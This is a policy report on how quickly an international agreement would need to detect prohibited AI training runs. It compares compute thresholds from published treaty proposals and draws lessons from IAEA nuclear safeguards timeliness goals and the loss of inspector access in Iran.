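# Detecting dangerous AI training in time as the computing power it needs shrinks

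## The question and the terms it needs

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. Governments have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear material and nuclear tests. Since about 2023, researchers have been working out how governments might verify limits on training advanced AI. Part of the problem is determining how soon inspectors would have to notice a violation for the discovery to be useful.

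Suppose a group of countries agrees that nobody will train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation, and one of them does it anyway. The training run takes four months and uses tens of thousands of chips, in a building that inspectors either do not know about or believe is used for something else. The run produces a set of files, which the developer can copy to another country. If inspectors learn of the run in its second month, someone can still cut the power. If they learn of it two months after it ends, other governments can prove a breach and impose penalties, but the model already exists and closing the building will not remove it.

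Inspections can therefore be very likely to detect a prohibited run but unlikely to detect it in time. Suppose that inspectors visit a site every 180 days, that a visit always reveals a prohibited run, finished or not, and that a run takes 100 days. Detection is then certain, but if the run starts on a random day, the chance that a visit falls while it is still going is 100 in 180, or about 56%. If the response time (the time from the first alarm to an action that stops the violation) is 30 days, the visit has to fall in the first 70 days of the run, and the chance drops to 39%. If the violator knows the timetable and starts the run the morning after a visit, the chance is zero.

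Some agreements have this difficulty to a lesser degree. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Because a seismograph registers only explosions that have already happened, the dispute was about whether tests would be detected at all, not how soon. Inspectors of nuclear material work to deadlines because they want to stop a bomb before anyone builds it, which makes their work a closer precedent for AI.

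How early detection must come also depends on the terms of the agreement. Daley imagines one between the United States and China that permits large training runs if the developer declares them in advance and accepts monitoring. Its purpose is to spare each side a surprise, so even a warning late in a secret run is useful, because the other side still has some weeks to prepare. Under an outright ban, detection must come before the model is finished. The prospect of being discovered later may still deter a government from trying, but late discovery can't prevent the model from being built, which is the purpose of the ban. Daley asks whether detection under any such scheme "would come soon enough to be useful", and answering that requires defining some terms and giving a few numbers.

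### Training, inference and the units of computing

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Post-training is the further training a developer does after the first and usually longest stage. It may use worked examples, people's ratings of the model's answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

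These distinctions matter to an inspector because most chips that run AI can also train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, points this out in the *Summary* of its research on verification. An operator can claim to be doing only inference, and someone has to check. Reinforcement learning makes the check harder because much of its computing goes into producing the model's attempts, which is itself inference.

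The usual unit for the amount of computing, or compute, is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse, especially because hardware tables tend to write the rate as "FLOPS".

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is the common yardstick for speed. A specification table from the University of Tübingen lists its main version at 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the weights follow a certain pattern. Without it, the peak is half as high, at 989 trillion, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. No training run sustains that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from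 memory or from one another. This report assumes that a run uses 40% of the peak, which is reasonable and gives 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100. This figure could underestimate violators' speed, because the chip's peak is twice as high in an 8-bit format, which some developers can use for training.

At this rate one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days at 40% of peak, and 10,000 of them about four years. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of at the time had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, and could complete the run in three weeks if all of it were used.

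Newer chips have displaced H100s, so that building may contain few of them. Analysts therefore convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, whatever chips provide it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the unit to estimate how much computing capacity the leading developers have. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may still differ a good deal in memory and in how fast their chips exchange data. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference hardware in November 2026 because FLOP/s leaves those things out. Links between chips also matter for large training runs, so a count of H100-equivalents is better read as an upper bound on what a cluster could train than as a prediction.

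### Why compute became the thing to monitor

Training needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and carry them across a border, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Most of the case for monitoring chips follows from that difference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that compute is necessary for advanced AI, that large amounts of it are hard to hide, that inspectors can measure it, and that governments can withhold it from those who break the rules. It concedes that the ability to withhold chips also makes them contested, since some countries already control their export.

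One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw 7 megawatts, not counting the servers around them or the cooling. In January 2026 the world's AI chips came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Very few companies design and make most of these chips. The UN panel estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest.

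Outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI chips from public documents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* does this for five vendors, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. This is good evidence that chips can be counted in bulk, but much weaker evidence that anyone could notice a few going missing. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.1% of a stock of 15 million, far too little to show up in a total estimated from sales figures. To detect a diversion of that size, inspectors would need records of where individual chips went.

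In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered having inspectors account for electricity or algorithms, but settled on AI chips, partly because the other resources have broader uses. For example, a new substation may serve a steelworks. A hall of AI chips has far fewer harmless uses, although one of them, ordinary inference, is very common.

Better algorithms reduce this advantage because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and so with fewer chips, less electricity and a smaller building. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models over time. If governments lower the limit to keep up, inspectors have to look for smaller, less conspicuous training runs.

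### Declared and undeclared sites

How inspectors could catch a party breaking a training limit depends largely on where it finds the chips. A declared site is a data centre that its operator or government has reported to the verifying body. In Daley's imagined agreement, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly run secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

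The operator of such a site can cheat by reporting a workload falsely, for instance by passing off a prohibited run as a permitted one, or by leaving some of the chips' work out of its reports. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that the declared work is what the operator claims from verifying that it accounts for everything the known data centres did. In both cases the inspectors already know where the site is and may have instruments there that run day and night, but they still have to tell forbidden computing from allowed computing.

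Inspectors cannot inspect an undeclared site until someone has found it. The site may be a secret data centre, or a large number of chips spread over many small premises. MIRI warns that close monitoring of big data centres gives would-be cheats a reason to spread a training run out this way. A developer can also rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement. The UN panel mentions this workaround, which no two-party treaty can prevent by itself. The time available for detection has to cover the search as well as the inspection. A search can easily take longer than a training run, but it can begin before the run starts, while the violator is still buying chips and arranging power.

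Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of being caught. They add that a violator could combine a little unreported time at known data centres with a modest hidden cluster, keeping each part too small to attract notice. The same reasoning applies to deadlines, since instruments that flag a forbidden run within a day at every declared site do little good if a hidden site would take a year to find.

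Baker and colleagues limit their study to "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak performance would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They chose this definition to follow the practice of leading developers. They argue against going much lower because inspectors would have to intrude on smaller clusters and eventually on consumer hardware, with methods precise enough to tell a small violation from statistical noise. These are good reasons, but they create a problem for anyone who wants to stop a particular dangerous capability, because the compute it requires will eventually fall below this threshold.

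### What is in force in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no agreement publicly known to be in force verifies a limit on AI training. The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, have only a dialogue. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

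The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account includes a training limit or inspections. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how even the military understanding would work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had cautioned that support from the top would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there were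 agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

In the United States, six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House at the end of September. It calls for strong internal controls and work with outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a more relevant scheme, in which companies would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. An inspector at a declared site would need roughly this kind of record.

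The tools are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them. They regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closer to usable. Experts disagree widely about hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's training. The UN panel reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

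## How nuclear inspectors set a deadline for detection

Nuclear inspectors have had numerical deadlines since the late 1970s. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and get most of their authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, under which they report their nuclear material to the agency and let its inspectors check the reports.

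Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the agency's 1972 model agreement, gives the aim of these checks as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for weapons or "for purposes unknown". The second phrase makes the inspectors' job easier because they do not have to work out what a government did with missing material (IAEA, 1985).

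Paragraph 28 gives no numbers, so a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, had to supply them. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four quantities that needed values: how much material counts as significant, how soon detection must come, how likely it must be, and how often inspectors may raise a false alarm. In 1977, after several years of work, the group proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Physics alone could not settle the values, and the IAEA wrote in 1985 that it had chosen reasonable ones by "technico-political judgement and consensus".

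### How much material, and how long it takes to use

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost in processing. For low enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

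Conversion time is the time needed to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table gives the quantities and conversion times from the latest edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). The last column gives the timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals come from the older edition that Cochran quotes.

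| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

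The times differ because some materials need more work than others before they can be used in a weapon. Irradiated fuel is highly radioactive and has to be reprocessed, which means chemically separating the plutonium from it. Low enriched uranium has to go through an enrichment plant again. Pure compounds need less work than mixtures and scrap, so they fall at the lower end of their range.

For all of these estimates, the IAEA assumes that the country has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The country lacks only the nuclear material. Most countries are far from this point and would need much longer to build a weapon. The agency's planners assumed the worst because inspectors who count fuel assemblies cannot detect work in an undeclared laboratory. The estimates leave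 out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the finished device, so they are slightly too short even for a country that has prepared everything.

The agency derived its goals from conversion times in two steps. It first set a detection time, which under the 1985 guide had to match the conversion time only in order of magnitude. It then adjusted that figure to suit conditions at real plants and its inspection resources. Every resulting goal is at or above the top of the range of conversion times. The goals for irradiated fuel (three months) and low enriched uranium (one year) equal the longest estimates, while the goal for plutonium metal is three to four times the conversion time.

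### What the goals mean at a plant

The detection goals determine how often inspectors visit. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes two kinds of check. Inspectors visit frequently to look for an abrupt diversion, in which a country removes a whole significant quantity within a short time. They also take a full inventory, usually once a year, to look for a protracted diversion, in which a country removes the same amount a little at a time.

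The protection that frequent visits give can be calculated as it was earlier for a 100-day training run, with the same assumptions and one visit per goal period. If plutonium metal takes 10 days to convert and visits are 30 days apart, the chance that a visit falls before the parts are ready is 10 in 30, or 33%. If conversion takes 7 days, the chance is 23%. For low enriched uranium with yearly visits, the chance is 25% if conversion takes three months and 100% if it takes twelve. Here too, a state that knows the timetable can bring the chance down to zero, but inspectors can counter this with unannounced visits, seals and cameras.

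The other two parameters, detection probability and false-alarm rate, matter most where a plant handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, because inspectors there cannot count items. Instead, they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is almost never zero because measurements are imperfect. In 1985 the IAEA planned for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. It expected follow-up on each discrepancy to make the final false-alarm rate far lower.

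These two targets conflict, and at a large plant nobody can meet both for one bomb's worth of material. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) consider a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. They calculate that the smallest loss accountancy could be expected to reveal is 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

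Basic statistics are enough to reconstruct that figure. Spent fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, so such a plant handles roughly 7,500 kg of it a year, and a 1% uncertainty is about 75 kg. If the errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, inspectors have to set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 123 kg, to keep false alarms at 5%. They will catch a real loss 95% of the time only if it exceeds the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 246 kg. On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate when nothing is missing.

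More frequent inventories would help in principle. Kuperman and colleagues cite work by Marvin Miller of MIT showing that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave little time for production. The IAEA instead adopted a looser goal for accountancy, based on what the instruments of the time could detect. In 1985 the agency maintained that a goal of one significant quantity was still achievable at most plants of this type, and that where it was not, inspectors still had some chance of detecting a smaller loss. At the plant in the example, that chance would have been very small, and the agency would have had to rely on seals, cameras and the presence of its inspectors.

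### Cochran's objections

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought both the quantities and the goals were wrong. He argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be several times smaller. If he is right, a country could build a weapon from an amount that inspectors have no duty to detect. Carlson and colleagues say some other experts hold a similar view, and they treat the quantity as something the agency could reduce.

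Cochran accepted the estimate of 7–10 days for converting metal into weapon parts. He compared it with 1945, when by his reckoning Los Alamos took nine days or less to finish the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. He called the one-month detection goal "puzzling" because a country could finish its weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice that the metal was missing. He considered three weeks too generous for most compounds and wanted each goal set at the lower end of the conversion time. He wrote that the agency did not meet even its own goals, because it lacked resources and member countries resisted more frequent visits.

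Cochran's third objection is the most serious for anybody setting a deadline. Even the 7–10 days would be too short to be useful. The agency's staff have to write a report, its Board of Governors has to consider it and report to the UN Security Council, and the council has to agree on a response. Cochran doubted that diplomatic pressure could stop a weapon in a month, and the diplomacy over Iran after 2002 went on for years. He concluded that faster inspection could not solve the problem, because the last step is too fast for anyone to interrupt, and that the prohibition had to apply to an earlier step. He argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not have significant quantities of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium at all, nor any reprocessing or enrichment plants.

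The IAEA had given its reasons two decades before. It described its detection goals as guidelines and said that it set the working goals for each plant "with their attainability in mind". It also saw catching violators as only part of its job. Most governments accept inspections because they want to show others that they are complying, and the agency compared its checks to airport security, which treats every bag as suspect without accusing any passenger. Member states and the international community were responsible for deciding how to respond to a violation, so the agency did not include response time in its calculation.

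This is a fair defence of imperfect goals. A government that faces a one-in-three chance of exposure within days, and near certainty within a month, may well decide against diverting anything. But it does not answer Cochran's point about prevention, because a goal that matches the conversion time "in order of magnitude" can still allow detection to come after the weapon parts exist. His own remedy faced a large political obstacle, though, because Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, none of them nuclear-armed, already had enrichment plants and showed no sign of giving them up.

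### When enrichment plants became small

Cochran worried about enrichment partly because of a change in technology. That change is the closest nuclear precedent for training runs that need fewer and fewer chips. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium in gas form through porous barriers and needs a great deal of electricity and space. Centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the isotopes, need much less of both.

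Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's example of a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (a measure of the effort of separating isotopes) a year. It could produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium annually, about one significant quantity. According to Miller, the plant would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts (the maximum draw of about 140 H100 chips) and occupy about 500 square metres (somewhat more than a basketball court). It also gives off very little for distant sensors to pick up. The gas inside is at such low pressure that a leak mostly draws air in.

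The change also reduced the time available for detection. A diffusion plant takes months to reach full production after being started up or rearranged, whereas a centrifuge plant takes hours. A government could therefore take over a declared plant that makes reactor fuel and switch it to weapon-grade uranium with little delay. It could save more time by starting with reactor fuel, which Cochran calculates can cut the separative work for one significant quantity from about 5,400 units to about 900. At Miller's plant, that would shorten the work from thirteen months to a little over two.

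Centrifuges kept improving after they replaced diffusion. The models that Cochran lists range from 2 separative work units a year to 300 for an American research machine, so the number of machines needed for the same output varies by a factor of 150. Progress in AI algorithms similarly reduces the computing power needed for training. But inspectors in 2022 were still looking for the same significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, whereas a compute threshold has to come down as algorithms improve.

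Inspectors added two main tools in this period, more in response to hidden programmes in general than to centrifuges. The first was environmental sampling, which came into use around 1995. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium, and inspectors can wipe these from surfaces and measure how enriched they are. Miller credits the technique with dramatically improving the agency's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at a declared plant. It could not reveal that the plant was making more low enriched uranium than it reported. It also cannot find an unknown site, because inspectors have to be in the building to take the sample.

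The second tool was a response to a failure in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on a weapon while under full safeguards. The agency had been checking declared sites and had no procedure for detecting a programme with no obvious links to them. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreement. Those that do must report more of their nuclear research, manufacturing and trade, and inspectors can go to places beyond the declared plants. By 2020 the protocol was in force in 136 countries, according to Carlson and colleagues.

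The same three authors doubt that the agency can find hidden plants on its own. It buys satellite images and searches public records, but tips from governments have been very important in most, if not all, known cases of non-compliance. Small plants thus made inspectors more dependent on national intelligence services and on signs of earlier steps, such as purchases and construction. Visiting declared plants more often would not have helped inspectors find hidden ones.

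### From fixed goals to a plan for each country

The wider search for hidden sites gave the agency a reason to relax some deadlines. The original goals assume that a country may have secret plants ready to process whatever it diverts. If inspectors are confident that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, its spent fuel is less immediately dangerous and they can check it less often. From about 2000 the agency applied this reasoning in countries with an Additional Protocol and a clean record, an approach called integrated safeguards. Carlson and colleagues report that the agency lengthened the goal for spent fuel from three months to twelve, and the goal for fresh fuel containing plutonium from one month to three. The agency later stopped using that set of rules on the advice of its standing advisory group.

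In the early 2000s, the IAEA began to develop the State-level approach, a separate inspection plan for each country, which replaced the earlier approach. Planning starts with acquisition path analysis, in which analysts work out the plausible sequences of steps by which the country could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. In one example from the IAEA, the country diverts spent fuel from a declared store, reprocesses it without permission at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a secret location. The analysts consider what is technically possible, not what the government intends.

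They then set objectives for detecting particular steps, giving priority to the steps that matter most. Each objective has a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. Finally, they choose which inspections and other checks to carry out, and how often, to meet the targets. The country's nuclear industry, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's past experience there all affect the result.

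Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, give an example of the difference this makes. The old rules required inspectors to close the accounts of an ordinary power reactor every twelve months. The best time is when the operator refuels the reactor, but refuellings are usually more than twelve months apart. Under a State-level approach, the agency may wait for the refuelling if it is satisfied with its checks on the rest of the path, such as the country's ability to separate plutonium.

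The agency's definition of detection time changed accordingly. The older glossary, which Cochran reproduces, defined it as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its detection, which was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step in an acquisition path, for instance from the diversion to the end of the path. Detection time now describes how long the violator still needs instead of setting a limit for the inspectors, and the count can begin at any step, not only at the removal of material. Inspectors have more time if a country has no enrichment industry than if it has a large one, and more time to detect the construction of a secret plant than the diversion of metal.

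The fixed goals are no longer a general standard, but they remain the default in some places. The 2022 glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts no longer has an entry listing one month, three months and one year. It still includes the conversion times, and a timeliness component in the inspection goal for each plant under the Safeguards Criteria, the uniform rules from around 1990. The agency still relies mainly on those rules where it has no State-level approach. In 2018, according to Carlson and colleagues, it was using the older plant-by-plant method in 11 of the 53 non-nuclear-weapon countries that had both nuclear facilities and an Additional Protocol.

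In 2012 several governments objected to this flexibility, complaining that the agency's board had never properly approved the new concept. Some also feared that plans made for individual countries would let politics influence inspections. Two explanatory reports and a resolution in 2014 settled the dispute for the time being. Kuperman and colleagues object on technical grounds. They argue that relaxed checks at declared plants are safe only if the agency can find every secret plant in the country and nobody can ship the material to a second country for processing, and they find both assumptions questionable.

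State-level approaches are also less open than the old rules. Those rules were the same everywhere for a given type of plant, and anyone who knew them could see whether inspectors had met them. A State-level approach is an internal document, so outsiders cannot check whether its deadlines are strict enough. Carlson and colleagues, who support the concept, want the agency to base timeliness on an estimate of how long each country would need to complete a major acquisition path. They suggest evaluating every country at least once a year and selecting some plants at random. For visits beyond the declared plants, they think where inspectors go matters more than how often.

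### Iran and the loss of access

Governments have for years made an estimate of this kind for Iran, called breakout time. It is usually the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, using its existing plants and stocks. It doesn't include the time needed to make the uranium into metal parts, so it is shorter than the time to a usable weapon. It also depends on the equipment a particular country has, whereas the agency's conversion times are the same for every country.

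The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to keep the breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then installed better centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60%. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American Secretary of State, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Monthly inspections could have missed an entire breakout. But other governments could expect some warning as long as inspectors came often and had instruments in the plants.

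That ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported on November 19 (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the latest quarter, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

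The agency last estimated the highly enriched stock at 440.9 kg, as of June 13, 2025. If all of it was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In a September 2026 report, the agency said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The older glossary's detection goal for such material was one month, but by early December 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the stock for almost eighteen months.

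Inspectors have also never seen the uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Iran has still not let them in, so they cannot check what is there. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency wrote in a confidential report of November 13 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the site.

The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has also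 cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme. For now, the agency has reduced its request to "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The safeguards system provides for a loss of access. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that if it could not verify that a country had diverted nothing, it would report this to its board and to the Security Council, as it would a suspected breach. Other governments would learn from such a report that they had lost their warning, but they would not get it back. Without inspections, they also lack the information to calculate a new deadline. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which should have lengthened the breakout time. The increase depends on which centrifuges still work, what is at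 Isfahan and where the uranium is, and the inspectors cannot establish any of these from outside.

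## Choosing the amount of AI training that must not go unnoticed

Nuclear inspectors base their "significant quantity" on the amount of material one bomb needs. Anyone setting a deadline for detecting AI training first needs an equivalent figure, because it determines how large a hidden cluster inspectors must look for and how long a violator would have to run it. Published proposals define this figure by the total compute of a training run, the speed of a cluster, or the number of unmonitored chips. It could also be defined by the capability of the finished model, which is what governments worry about.

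### What an inspector could measure

Total training compute is the most common measure. A developer can estimate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). A cloud company can also calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, without seeing the developer's code or data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists this among the measure's main advantages. Someone watching a building from outside cannot calculate the total, because it builds up over months and depends on what the chips were doing.

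The total also depends on what the treaty counts. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first stage of training. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeated it too often for regulators to keep measuring it. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The 1% figure predates o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the large reinforcement-learning runs that followed, so the broader definition now looks safer.

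Cluster speed, in FLOP/s, is easier to check because it is a property of the hardware, so inspectors can establish it from an inventory before any training starts. A limit on speed also sets a minimum duration for a run of any given size. But a cluster serving chatbot users can be as fast as one training a prohibited model. A violator can also use a slower cluster for longer, or link several together.

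Counting unmonitored chips is the approach closest to nuclear accountancy. Inspectors compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number they find at declared sites, and the difference is the number missing. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that the absolute number of missing chips matters, not their share of the world's stock. Ten thousand missing chips can train the same model whether the world has one million chips or a hundred million. The count misses prohibited training on chips that inspectors already know about and on hardware that the treaty does not cover, such as consumer graphics cards.

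Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but they require a model to test. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit on capability, but settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors could test copies saved during a run at a declared site and order a pause, as the draft treaty allows, but they couldn't test a model at a hidden site until someone found the run. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't use fine-tuning and similar techniques to draw out everything it can do.

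No single unit of measurement is enough. A workable arrangement, roughly the one in MIRI's draft, is to define the prohibition in total FLOP, have inspectors search for unmonitored chips, and use capability tests to judge whether the FLOP limit is still low enough.

### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four name a compute limit: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and MIRI's draft, all from 2025. As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the number of H100s that would reach the prohibited total in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

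| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training needs monitoring or a licence above | Limits on clusters | H100s to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 290,000 |
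| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | 290,000 |

The FLOP limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. The largest training run known in mid-2026, Grok 4's, was half the size that Miotti and Aguirre would prohibit. Their FLOP limits would therefore have allowed every publicly known model, though the developers of the largest would have needed a licence. MIRI's limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was still near the state of the art in August 2025.

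Caps on cluster speed can matter more than caps on total FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would permit clusters of up to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Their speed cap therefore limits a run on one cluster more than their FLOP cap does. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times higher, so the largest cluster it permits would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days at the same 40%.

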